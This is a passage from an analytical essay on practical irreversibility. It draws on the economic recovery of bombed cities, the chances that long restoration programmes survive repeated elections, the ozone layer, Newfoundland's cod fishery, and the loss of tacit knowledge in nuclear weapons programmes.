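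The state's resources count as help the villagers can realistically expect only if the state is likely to use them for the villagers. The Tanzanian government could afford an excavator, but that doesn't make the swamp recoverable for the villagers.

Pols and Romijn also argue that one loss can make later losses harder to reverse, because it leaves people with fewer resources. In Kisarawe, the longer walk for water made farming less productive, and plantation wages were too low to buy the food and other goods that people had produced for themselves. When the company went bankrupt, the villagers lost those jobs too, and they could not return to their old way of life because the land and water were gone.

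The effect is strongest for people who live close to subsistence, because they can pay for repairs only with what is left after meeting basic needs. Suppose a village earns 20,000 dollars a year and needs 18,000 to live on. It can save 2,000 a year, so it needs three years to save for a well that costs 6,000. If its income falls by 5%, its savings fall by half and the well takes six years. If its income falls by 10%, it can save nothing and cannot pay for the well.

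Aid can make up the difference, but an affected community has little power to demand it once the company responsible has failed. Pols and Romijn suggest governments could require investors to pay into a fund before a project begins and agree in advance what they will pay if it runs into trouble. If Tanzania had done this in Kisarawe, there might have been money to dig out the swamp after Sun Biofuels went bankrupt.

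## Why bombed cities recovered quickly and what did not recover

Most studies comparing bombed and untouched cities after the Second World War find that the bombed cities regained their populations within about twenty years, even though heavier damage usually costs more to reverse. Economists can make this comparison because the bombing flattened some cities, left others in the same country untouched, and stopped abruptly. Places that permanently lost particular groups of people seem to have done worse, even where the buildings survived.

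### Japanese cities after 1945

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, mostly in the last five months of the war. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) reports that the raids destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half of those in the target cities. They killed 300,000 people and made 40% of the population homeless. The median target lost 51% of its built-up area, about the same as Tokyo.

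Davis and Weinstein examined whether this destruction permanently changed the relative sizes of Japanese cities. They used census figures for 303 cities that had more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. About 80% of these had escaped almost unharmed and served as a comparison group. The economists measured the damage to each city by its dead and missing as a share of its 1940 population, and by buildings destroyed per resident.

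In their model, each city has a normal size, and shocks such as bombing push it away from that size for a time. If $s_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of city $i$'s share of the total population at time $t$, then

$$s_{i,t} = \Omega_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{i,t+1} = \rho\,\varepsilon_{i,t} + \nu_{i,t+1}$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is the city's normal size, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is its current distance from that size, and $\nu$ is a new shock. The number $\rho$ is the fraction of a shock that remains after one period. A wartime shock of $\nu$ therefore changes a city's growth in the next period by $(\rho - 1)\nu$.

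To estimate $\rho - 1$, Davis and Weinstein regressed each city's growth from 1947 to 1960 on its growth from 1940 to 1947. A coefficient of 0 would mean that bombed cities grew no faster than other cities after the war and so made up none of their losses, while −1 would mean they made up all of them. With a coefficient of −0.76, a city whose relative size fell from 100 to 70 because of bombing would be back to about 92 by 1960.

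A city's wartime growth also depended on factors other than bombing, such as the end of an earlier boom. Davis and Weinstein therefore used only the part of wartime growth predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings, which together explained about 41% of the variation.

The coefficient for 1960 was −1.05, which implies a complete recovery. But this could overstate the effect of recovery if American bombers hit fast-growing cities hardest, because those cities would have grown quickly after the war anyway. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for prewar growth, the coefficient for 1960 was −0.76, so bombed cities had regained about three quarters of their lost growth. The coefficient for 1965 was −1.03, which implies that they had regained all of it by then.

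Davis and Weinstein conclude that the effect of the bombing vanished completely in less than 20 years. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the standard error of the 1965 estimate is 0.16. The true coefficient could plausibly be close to −0.7, in which case a typical bombed city would still have had more than a quarter of its loss left to recover. However, the results clearly rule out that the cities never recovered.

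A more serious objection is that most of the missing people hadn't died. In the 144 cities with any casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population. Most of those who left did so because their homes had burned down, and they may have returned when they could. If so, their return tells us little about whether a city can recover from losing its people.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a better test because returning refugees could not have made up for the deaths there. In Davis and Weinstein's data, which understate the deaths, the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Both cities still went back to their earlier growth trends.

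Hiroshima took somewhat longer than other cities. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, estimate that its population returned to trend around twenty years after the bombing. It regained its old level in half that time, going from about 350,000 before the bombing to 137,000 in November 1945 and 357,000 in 1955. The City of Hiroshima's *Hiroshima today* gives a population of almost 1.17 million for August 2025, but later totals are less useful for judging recovery because the city had by then absorbed many neighbouring towns and villages.

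### Whether a large enough shock can tip a city into decline

A city might recover from moderate damage but not from extreme damage. Firms want to be near their suppliers and customers, so if bombing drives out enough firms, the rest may leave too. The city would then settle at a smaller size and stay there even after the bombing ended, an effect called hysteresis. Economists say such a city has multiple equilibria, meaning more than one stable size.

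Japanese firms depended on their neighbours. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) cites American survey figures for October 1944 to July 1945. Output fell by nearly three quarters in factories that bombs had hit, by just over half in undamaged factories in bombed cities, and by a quarter in cities that were not bombed. Being in a bombed city was therefore associated with an extra loss of about 25 percentage points, and a direct hit with a further loss of roughly the same size.

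To look for tipping points, Davis and Weinstein followed eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. National manufacturing output fell by nearly 90% between 1941 and 1946, a much larger shock than the fall in population. If there were tipping points, cities and industries would regain their old share of national output after smaller losses but settle at a lower share after losses above some threshold. The data fitted a single stable share better. By 1969 cities had typically regained both their share of manufacturing and the particular industries they had before the war.

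The same industries came back, which is surprising because a city's harbour or plain may determine how many people can live there but seldom determines whether they make ceramics or machine parts. But the test relies on the strong assumption that every city and industry has its tipping point at the same percentage loss. If Tokyo's metalworkers could survive a 60% loss and a small town's printers only a 30% loss, the test might miss both thresholds.

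Bosker, Brakman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Germany in *Looking for multiple equilibria when geography matters* (2007). They used the same method but allowed each city's growth to depend on what happened to the cities around it. Their evidence favoured two stable sizes rather than one, although it was weaker when they ignored neighbouring cities. A German city could therefore have recovered from a moderate loss but settled at a different size after a large one. The results differ on how common tipping points are, but both are compatible with most bombed cities recovering.

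### Germany, Vietnam and Laos

After the war, East and West Germany rebuilt under different governments. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2002), in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II*, applied a method used earlier for Japanese cities to German ones. Bombing had a significant but temporary effect on city growth in West Germany and in Germany as a whole, but this was not true of East Germany. Brakman and colleagues think the most likely reason is the difference between the two economic systems.

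Similar destruction had different long-term effects in East and West Germany, which is important evidence against judging reversibility by damage alone. The comparison doesn't show which part of the East German system mattered. Central planners decided where to build factories and housing, the state took over much private property, and many people left for the West. Any of these could have prevented a bombed city from regaining its old position.

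*The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó, 2012) finds that destroyed housing held back West Germany's economy until cities had rebuilt their homes. Urban factories stood partly idle because they had too few workers, while the rural economy grew as its workforce expanded. The amount of damage therefore affected how long recovery took but did not prevent it.

Miguel and Roland (2006), in *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, studied a poorer country, using American military records to compare 584 Vietnamese districts by how heavily each was bombed. Since heavily bombed districts might have differed from the rest in other ways, Miguel and Roland also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the former border between North and South Vietnam, to isolate the effect of the bombing. They found no robust negative effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density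 through 2002. They conclude that local recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions", but caution that other settings need further study.

Neighbouring Laos seems to be such a setting. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) describes a devastating legacy from the American bombing there in the 1960s and 1970s, one of the most intense campaigns in history. Many of the bombs failed to explode and remain in the ground, where decades later they still endanger anyone who farms or builds on it.

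The danger from radiation in Hiroshima passed quickly, despite rumours in 1945 that nothing would grow there for 75 years. According to city government figures cited by Takeda and Yamagishi, radiation at the centre of the blast had fallen to a millionth of its initial level after one week. A typhoon in September probably washed away much of the remaining contamination.

### Lost scientists and lost buildings

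Studies of whole cities can't easily separate the effects of losing people from the effects of losing buildings, because bombing causes both. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) separated these effects in German science departments. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of whom were Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost much of their space, so Waldinger could compare how each loss affected research.

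Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Dismissing the most distinguished scientists reduced output much more. Losing 10% of its buildings and facilities reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect disappeared over time.

Equipment can also be hard to replace. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment suffered a substantial and lasting fall in research output. Any builder can put up another lecture hall, but an instrument that a team has spent years adapting to its experiments may be almost as hard to replace as a colleague. Much of modern science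 also depends more on expensive equipment than German science did in the 1930s. How specialized the lost thing was may predict a lasting loss better than whether it was a person or an object.

In *Social Structure and Development* (2011), Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and James Robinson studied a much larger loss of people, the Holocaust in Russia. Cities where the Holocaust was most severe grew less afterwards and had worse economic and political outcomes after the Soviet Union collapsed. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this was partly because most Russian Jews had worked in white-collar jobs, so their murder left these cities with a much smaller middle class. However, they could not rule out other causes.

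Hiroshima recovered after also losing a large part of its population, but researchers measured that recovery by population, so any newcomer could replace someone who had died. A physics department could not replace a dismissed physicist with just anyone. The atomic bomb also killed people in all occupations, while the Nazis removed particular groups that did much of the work in certain professions.

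### Why people went back to the ruins

Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery of Japanese cities mainly to location. Bombs don't remove a harbour, a river or a wide plain, so people still have reasons to live in a place after its buildings are destroyed. Regional population figures support this view. Japan's most densely settled regions in 1600 were mostly still its most densely settled in 1998, with a correlation of 0.76 between regional densities in the two years, even though the country had industrialized.

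A place can also lose its reason for being large. Kure grew by 50% between 1925 and 1940 because the Japanese navy had a major arsenal there. After heavy bombing, it returned to its pre-war size as demand for warships disappeared. Davis and Weinstein left Kure out of their data because its decline had a cause other than the bombing. It is still relevant to judging whether a loss is reversible, because it illustrates that rebuilding houses does not bring back the jobs that drew people to live there.

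Location explains what happened inside Hiroshima less well. The bomb destroyed almost every building within two kilometres of the centre but did much less damage further out. By November 1945, the areas more than three kilometres from the blast had 142% of their earlier population because survivors had moved there. Most of the city is flat and close to water, so people had little obvious geographical reason to move back to the centre.

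They moved back anyway. Takeda and Yamagishi divided the city into 174 blocks and compared each block's population growth after the bombing with its earlier loss. The coefficient for 1950 was −0.71, where −1 again means complete recovery. Allowing for site features such as altitude, soil, water and distance to a station moved it to −0.84, whereas it should have moved towards 0 if the centre had recovered because of its location. Among blocks within three kilometres of the centre, the coefficient was −0.90.

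Some of the block populations for these years are estimates based partly on how many buildings the bomb destroyed, which could distort the result. But in a separate test, a block's population density in 1936 predicted its 1950 density much better than its density just after the bombing did. The old pattern also returned in Nagasaki (coefficient −0.88), where the bomb hit the outskirts rather than the centre.

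Takeda and Yamagishi think people returned largely because they expected others to return. A shopkeeper has little reason to rebuild in an empty district unless customers will soon come back. Their model of the city reproduces the recovery only when it includes the benefits of being near other people and businesses. The model also has another possible outcome, in which the centre stays empty because everyone expects it to.

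Several things could have persuaded people that the centre would recover. The city government published a rebuilding plan, the tram network and the ruined castle still marked the old centre, and people told each other stories of rebuilding. Property rights also remained in force, although the bomb had killed many landowners. The evidence that expectations drove the recovery is indirect, because nobody surveyed what people believed in 1945 and the alternative outcome, in which the centre stayed empty, comes only from a simulation. The model's main estimates are also based on where people chose to live and work between 1955 and 1975, after the fastest part of the recovery.

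Expectations may also explain why the same industries returned to the same cities. Davis and Weinstein took this return as evidence that each city had only one stable pattern, but they acknowledge that they could not observe expectations. If everyone expected Nagoya to make machinery again, machinery firms would have gone back there even if a different pattern had been possible. The data can't easily distinguish between these two explanations.

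In Yokohama, people could not return to the old centre for nearly ten years after the war because the US Army had requisitioned it, and the city's centre moved to an area with better transport. This is only one case, and the transport links may have mattered as much as the requisition. But it is consistent with the idea that recovery depends on owners and businesses being able to return before they settle somewhere else.

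Surviving people and infrastructure also helped. Outside Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most residents of bombed cities lived through the raids, so the workers and managers who knew how to run the factories were usually still available. Davis and Weinstein also point out that bombs did much less damage to public infrastructure than to other property. Trains through Hiroshima resumed within hours of the atomic bomb. Photographs of the ruins therefore exaggerate the loss, since they show the burnt houses but not the working water mains or the survivors' skills.

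Government aid explains little of the difference between cities. Davis and Weinstein estimate that it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in Tokyo, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Osaka between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55% to 96%. The four places that received the most aid per person were small northern cities that American bombers had never targeted. Hiroshima's reconstruction budget in 1947 was about 2.5% of the estimated total cost. At that rate, the work would have taken about 40 years. Between 1945 and 1950, the city provided only 3,000 units of public housing, although the bomb had destroyed or damaged more than 70,000 buildings.

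Hiroshima's public budget alone would therefore have made its losses look practically irreversible in 1947. The city recovered because residents and businesses did much of the rebuilding themselves, so an estimate of the resources available for restoration has to include private effort. Aid may still have been important to Japan as a whole. Most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies went to people and firms regardless of location, so a comparison between cities cannot detect their effect.

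### What a full city does not show

Nearly all of these studies compare bombed places with other places in the same country, which shows whether the bombed places caught up but not how much poorer the war left the country as a whole. If bombing made every district in Vietnam 20% poorer, a comparison of districts would find no effect. In Japan, total manufacturing output did not return to its wartime peak until the early 1960s, or to its earlier trend until near the end of that decade.

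Population is also a poor measure of prosperity. In Kobe, population recovered from the 1995 earthquake much better than incomes did. Hiroshima's economy also changed as it recovered. According to the *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* on the city in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, light industries such as food processing led the early recovery. Heavy industry re-established itself only by the mid-1950s.

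A census also does not show whether the same people still live in a place. Hiroshima's city government estimates that 140,000 people had died from the atomic bomb by the end of 1945. The bomb also destroyed Nakajima, an old commercial district near the centre, where the Peace Memorial Park now stands. The city regained its population and its busy centre, but the families and shops of Nakajima did not come back. Measured by its old size, Hiroshima recovered within ten years, but the loss of the community that lived in Nakajima is irreversible in principle.

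Most of the cities that recovered also had advantages that many damaged societies lack. Japan and West Germany had working governments after the war and economies that soon grew quickly, so people could find jobs in the rebuilt cities and firms could expect customers. The bombing had ended, and most of the land was safe to use. Takeda and Yamagishi note that shocks other than wartime destruction often have lasting effects on where people live and work. They suggest that people tend to expect a bombed city to recover, but may not expect the same after other kinds of loss.

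## Restoration time compared with elections, careers and generations

Most of the bombed cities regained their populations within about twenty years, soon enough for many survivors of the raids to see it. If recovery had taken two hundred years, the cities might have ended up just as large, but nobody who lost a home in the war would have benefited. Whether a loss is practically irreversible therefore depends partly on how long restoration takes compared with the periods that matter to people.

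The newer IPCC definition measures recovery against "the time scale of interest" but leaves people to choose that time scale. Climate scientists can pick one to suit their question, such as how high the sea will be in 2100, but a society has no obvious choice. Whatever time scale it chooses, it has to compare that with the restoration time, which runs from the start of a serious effort until people reach the agreed reference state.

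People who have lost something can wait only a limited time to get it back. A farmer who loses her land at sixty gains little from getting it back in forty years, even if the work goes to plan. The people restoring it also have a horizon, the period over which they plan and can keep a commitment. A country's people might be willing to wait eighty years for a forest and still never get it, because their governments stop paying for the planting after six years.

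### What runs out, and when

In most democracies an electoral term lasts four or five years, and a restoration's funding is usually the first thing at risk when the term ends. A new government can stop the work by leaving it out of the next budget, without repealing anything.

Officials may work for thirty or forty years, but few stay in one post that long. Over a thirty-year restoration, nearly everyone who designed the programme will retire or move on, and their successors may not know why the original team chose one method over another. Even a well-funded programme can then fail if nobody has trained replacements.

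About 25 years, or one generation, after a loss, many of the adults who witnessed it have died or are too old to press for restoration. After two or three generations, no eyewitnesses remain, and demand for restoration may disappear too, partly because people's idea of what is normal has changed. Officials could still have the money and skill to finish the work, but few voters would complain if they stopped.

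### The odds of lasting thirty years

Suppose a restoration programme takes 30 years and goes through seven elections, one every four years. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each election, independent of the others, its chance of surviving all seven is $0.8^7$, or about 21%. With a 95% chance at each election, it is about 70%. In general, the chance of surviving $n$ elections is $p^n$, where $p$ is the chance of surviving each one.

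| Length of programme | Elections before it finishes | 80% at each election | 90% at each election | 95% at each election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 30 years | 7 | 21% | 48% | 70% |
| 60 years | 14 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
| 100 years | 24 | 0.5% | 8% | 29% |

A programme with an 80% chance of surviving each election has better than even odds of surviving three elections, but not four. For even odds of lasting 30 years, it needs about a 91% chance at each election. The last row would apply to a century-long groundwater cleanup if it needed political approval after every election.

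By definition, a loss is practically irreversible only if restoration is "very unlikely". A 4% chance of lasting meets that requirement, but a 21% chance, though poor, does not.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, and it could make the estimate of survival too high or too low. Some programmes are much more likely to survive elections than others, and nobody can be sure at the start which ones. Suppose half of all programmes survive every election and the other half have only a 60% chance each time. On average, 80% survive their first election, as before. But about 51% survive all seven, rather than the 21% implied by independence, because the fragile programmes mostly fail early. A programme that has survived three elections has about a 93% chance of surviving the next.

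One election can also affect later ones. According to *Elections have big consequences that last for decades*, American voters who narrowly elect a legislator may keep re-electing that person, who continues to vote in much the same way. A single close election may therefore determine whether a programme is safe for several more elections or faces the same hostile legislators for decades.

The risk can also grow over time. Suppose a programme has a 95% chance of surviving each of its first four elections but only a 70% chance of surviving each of the last three, when fewer people remember what it is for. Its chance of surviving all seven is then 28%.

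Cancellation isn't always final, because supporters may try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied American referendums on preserving land. Municipalities where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums. Suppose a programme has an 80% chance of surviving each election while it is running, and a 50% chance of restarting at each election after a cancellation. In the long run it will be active about 71% of the time, so thirty years of work would take about 42 years if nothing decays during the gaps.

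Early visible progress can make a restoration programme more likely to last. If people can see results by the third election, and this raises the programme's chance of surviving each election from 80% to 95% from then on, its chance of lasting all 30 years rises from 21% to about 50%. If the results appear only in time for the sixth election, the chance is about 30%. This is a reason to restore something people can use, such as one clean stretch of a river, before spending ten years on groundwork for the whole basin. But an early success can also make the job look finished.

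### How long commitments last in practice

The probabilities above are illustrations, and real ones are hard to find. Some evidence suggests that voters give politicians little reason to spend money on later benefits. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used American data on disasters, government spending and elections, and found that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about 15 dollars in future damage.

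Later research suggests that voters are less short-sighted than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes 2022 work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that found more public interest in preparedness than earlier research had suggested. Legislators, however, typically think the public cares more about relief. The earlier and later findings could both be right, since people may favour preparedness when asked about it but not notice it when they vote. Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness.

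In the months after a loss, restoration looks like relief spending, and politicians can expect some credit for it. Twenty years later it looks more like preparedness spending, because taxpayers pay now for a benefit that may still be a decade away.

Evidence from earlier societies suggests that caution after a disaster lasts about a generation. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the decades before and after seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. They measured how high each settlement stood above the nearest river or stream. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements higher above the water than in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, the height of new settlements returned to about its pre-flood level, and it showed no clear trend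 over the following two generations.

Fanta and colleagues conclude that people act on the memory of a flood only while eyewitnesses are alive, and that written chronicles make little difference to ordinary behaviour. They inferred this from where people settled, which could have other explanations. Villagers needed water every day but might meet an extreme flood only once in several generations, so survivors' grandchildren may have known the risk and accepted it. Safe land may also have become scarce as the population grew. In a separate test on 252 settlements, the share of new ones inside flood zones did not differ significantly before and after the floods. The study is fairly good evidence that caution fades after about a generation, but weaker evidence that forgetting is the cause.

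The Economist applied these results to New Orleans, according to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen in the state again. When Hurricane Katrina struck 40 years later, engineers still hadn't finished the flood defences that Congress had authorized after Betsy.

Laws can last much longer than public attention. Since 1900, American states have held hundreds of referendums with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Of more than 800 policies in these votes, those that narrowly passed had just under an 80% chance of being in force a century later, compared with just under 40% for those that narrowly failed. Since both groups had almost the same support, most of the difference probably comes from the result of the vote.

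If 80% of policies are still in force after a century, each has the equivalent of about a 99% chance of surviving any four-year period. At that rate, a 30-year programme would have about a 94% chance of lasting. That estimate is too optimistic for most restorations, because a policy counted as in force even if only some version of it remained. Policies also seem to persist less where politicians can bargain over amounts, as they do with taxes. A restoration programme could remain in force for decades while its budget shrank to almost nothing.

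The most likely explanation for this persistence is that people stop paying attention to a policy after the vote. There is little sign that they come to like it more. Inattention would therefore protect a restoration that continues by default but endanger one that needs a new decision every year. The same inattention also makes losses last. If a government abolishes a court by statute, later governments may leave it abolished for a century simply because nobody raises the subject.

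### The ozone layer and Newfoundland's cod

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to replace the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals can stay in the air for decades or centuries. A government scientist quoted in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) said their levels over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and had since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared. As of 2025, the hole was projected to recover around the late 2060s. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a recovery date in the 2070s.

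The restoration will take at least eighty years from the treaty's signing, or about three generations. A programme of that length would face 21 American presidential elections by 2070. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each election, it would have less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. With a 95% chance each time, it would have about a 34% chance. The treaty has already survived ten of those elections, so its chance of surviving each one is probably much better than 80%.

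Voters would have trouble seeing the progress because the size of the Antarctic ozone hole can change sharply from one year to the next. During the main part of the 2025 season, the hole covered 18.7 million square kilometres on average, making it the fifth smallest since 1992. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the ozone shortage at its peak that year was more than 25% smaller than the 1990 to 2010 average. A year later the hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing*. Scientists attribute the change to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole's area was 31% above the average of the past 20 years, but its depth was close to average, according to Universe Today's *This Year's Antarctic Ozone Hole Was One of the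 Largest*.

NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 ozone hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak. That difference is smaller than the change in the hole's average size between 2025 and 2026. Anyone judging the Montreal Protocol by the hole's size over a single electoral term could easily conclude that it had failed.

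Detecting ozone recovery takes decades of measurements that someone must keep funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

The ozone layer's recovery needs much less yearly funding. Once companies stopped making most of the chemicals that deplete it, the ozone layer could begin to recover naturally, and governments mainly had to keep the ban in force. But a ban helps only with the emissions it covers. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

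The northern cod off Newfoundland have recovered less predictably. After decades of overfishing, Canada closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. The government expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted 32, through ten federal elections. Ministers allowed small inshore catches for much of that time. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. In the 1980s, boats had often caught more than 200,000 tonnes a year.

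Part of the official improvement in northern cod came from a change in the reference state rather than growth in the stock. In 2023, government scientists revised their model and lowered the size below which they class the stock as critically depleted, which moved it into a better category.

The cod were slow to return, and this was a bigger obstacle to restoring them than elections, since the restrictions outlasted several changes of government. A fish-plant worker who was 30 when the fishery closed was 62 when it reopened, so if she wanted her old working life back, the loss was practically irreversible for her. The province can wait longer, and its fishery has partly returned and may still grow.

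Both restorations depended mainly on stopping something, so they are good evidence that governments can keep a ban in place for decades. They provide much less evidence about restorations that need continuous spending and trained staff, such as rebuilding a profession.

### Whether a long restoration is merely slow

It would be odd to call the ozone layer irreversibly damaged when it is on course to recover in about fifty years. Perhaps a loss that takes a long time to restore is still reversible, and restoration time shouldn't be a criterion.

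The argument that a slow recovery should not count as an irreversible loss is good when recovery continues by itself and the people concerned can wait for it. It is much weaker when every stage needs new money or new staff, because each extra year is another chance for somebody to stop the work. A forest that regrows unaided in sixty years and an archive that needs sixty annual grants have the same restoration time, but the forest is far more likely to recover. The argument also assumes that restoration has begun. If a repair would take 20 years but no government has started it, calling the recovery slow is misleading.

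Governments can also extend their planning horizons by writing a restoration target into law, setting money aside in a fund reserved for it, or giving the work to an agency that ministers don't control. If a restoration costs 0.5 billion a year for 30 years, a fund earning 2% a year above inflation could cover it with about 11 billion at the start. Later parliaments would not have to find the money, though they might still pass a law to take it. An independent agency could keep experienced staff through changes of government and continue publishing measurements when the results were disappointing.

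These devices work largely by changing the default, so that a restoration continues unless a government acts to end it, rather than stopping unless each new government renews it. The referendum evidence suggests that this could make a large difference. If a protected fund raised a 30-year programme's chance of surviving each election from 80% to 95%, the programme would probably finish, whereas without the fund it would probably fail.

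How well a safeguard protects a long restoration depends on the rules behind it. A legislature that can create an agency by a simple majority can usually abolish it the same way, while a treaty is harder to abandon quietly because other governments may object. Stronger protection can also hold a later generation to a target that it has good reason to change. An assessor should therefore ask how difficult it would be to undo a safeguard, and who would gain from doing so.

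None of these devices gives the people who suffered the loss more time to wait. Someone near the end of her working life needs faster restoration or, if that is impossible, compensation.

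## Loss of the knowledge needed to rebuild

A restoration with secure funding and decades to run can still fail if nobody knows how to do the work. Waiting can do harm because the remaining experts grow old. An assessor therefore has to find out whether enough know-how survives to rebuild what was lost, or whether people would have to rediscover the methods.

### Where know-how survives

Suppose a bell foundry closes. The recipe for the bronze is in a notebook, but the founder judged by eye when the metal was ready to pour. The mould-maker and the tuner each knew only their own part of the work, so no single employee could have made a bell. Nobody had copied the shapes of the moulding boards onto paper, and the foundry relied on a supplier to know which clay to send. Anyone who reopens the foundry thirty years later with only the notebook will know what goes into the bronze but little else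 about making a bell.

The notebook contains explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store and copy. The founder's ability to judge hot metal by eye is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by doing and from one another. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which few cyclists can explain and nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions.

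Documents often lack even the knowledge that people could have written down. Authors leave out what every colleague already knows, as well as details they don't realize matter. Materials also change after a document is finished, because suppliers close and their replacements sell slightly different products.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. The physics is in textbooks, but building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which would die out if designers stopped work and trained no successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent it to some extent instead of copying it. Many people would welcome this loss, but the evidence is relevant to any complex skill that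 somebody may one day want back.

The first atomic bomb was much harder to build than physicists had expected. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Eugene Wigner told a fellow physicist that designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, from 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Some were purifying plutonium, which the first plan had not included, but many were solving practical problems such as how to build a gun that could fire two pieces of uranium together fast enough and still fit in an aircraft.

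If explicit knowledge were enough, later countries should have needed much less time, especially those that had the American design.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
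| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Scraps of Soviet data |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed information about the American bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviet team set out to copy the bomb, but their leader said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British team included people who had helped design the original and who wrote a manual from memory. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't react with. They also couldn't cast the explosive charges to the exact shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

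MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can work out from these durations how long the design alone would take. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took up much of the time, and some had far less money than the Americans. The kinds of problems the teams met are better evidence, because most were practical ones that the teams could not solve with a diagram.

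The sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement, which they had gained by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. Many of them opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to say so, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

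Later builders have the great advantage of knowing that the goal is attainable. The Soviet Union expanded its modest research effort into an all-out programme only after the Americans showed in 1945 that the atomic bomb worked. French officials doubted that any country but a superpower could build one until Britain did. Knowing which routes had succeeded also let later teams skip some of the others. Such knowledge may have helped even more with the hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight.

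A country could also find some of the skills elsewhere, for example among nuclear power engineers or specialists in shaped explosives, and it might settle for a cruder weapon. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*, three of them produced a workable design in about three years of part-time work. However, they did not have to build the weapon, and the Soviet and British teams had struggled most with building theirs.

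Together, these points make uninvention a delay rather than a permanent loss. MacKenzie and Spinardi largely accept this, and compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without stopping it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the institutions and materials and changing what the weapons mean to people.

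A determined government could probably reverse even a two-generation lapse in bomb-making. We can't assume the same of other skills, because every country in the table made the bomb a national project with hundreds or thousands of staff. Hardly anyone would fund an effort like that to revive a method of teaching deaf children or repairing old organs.

### Fogbank

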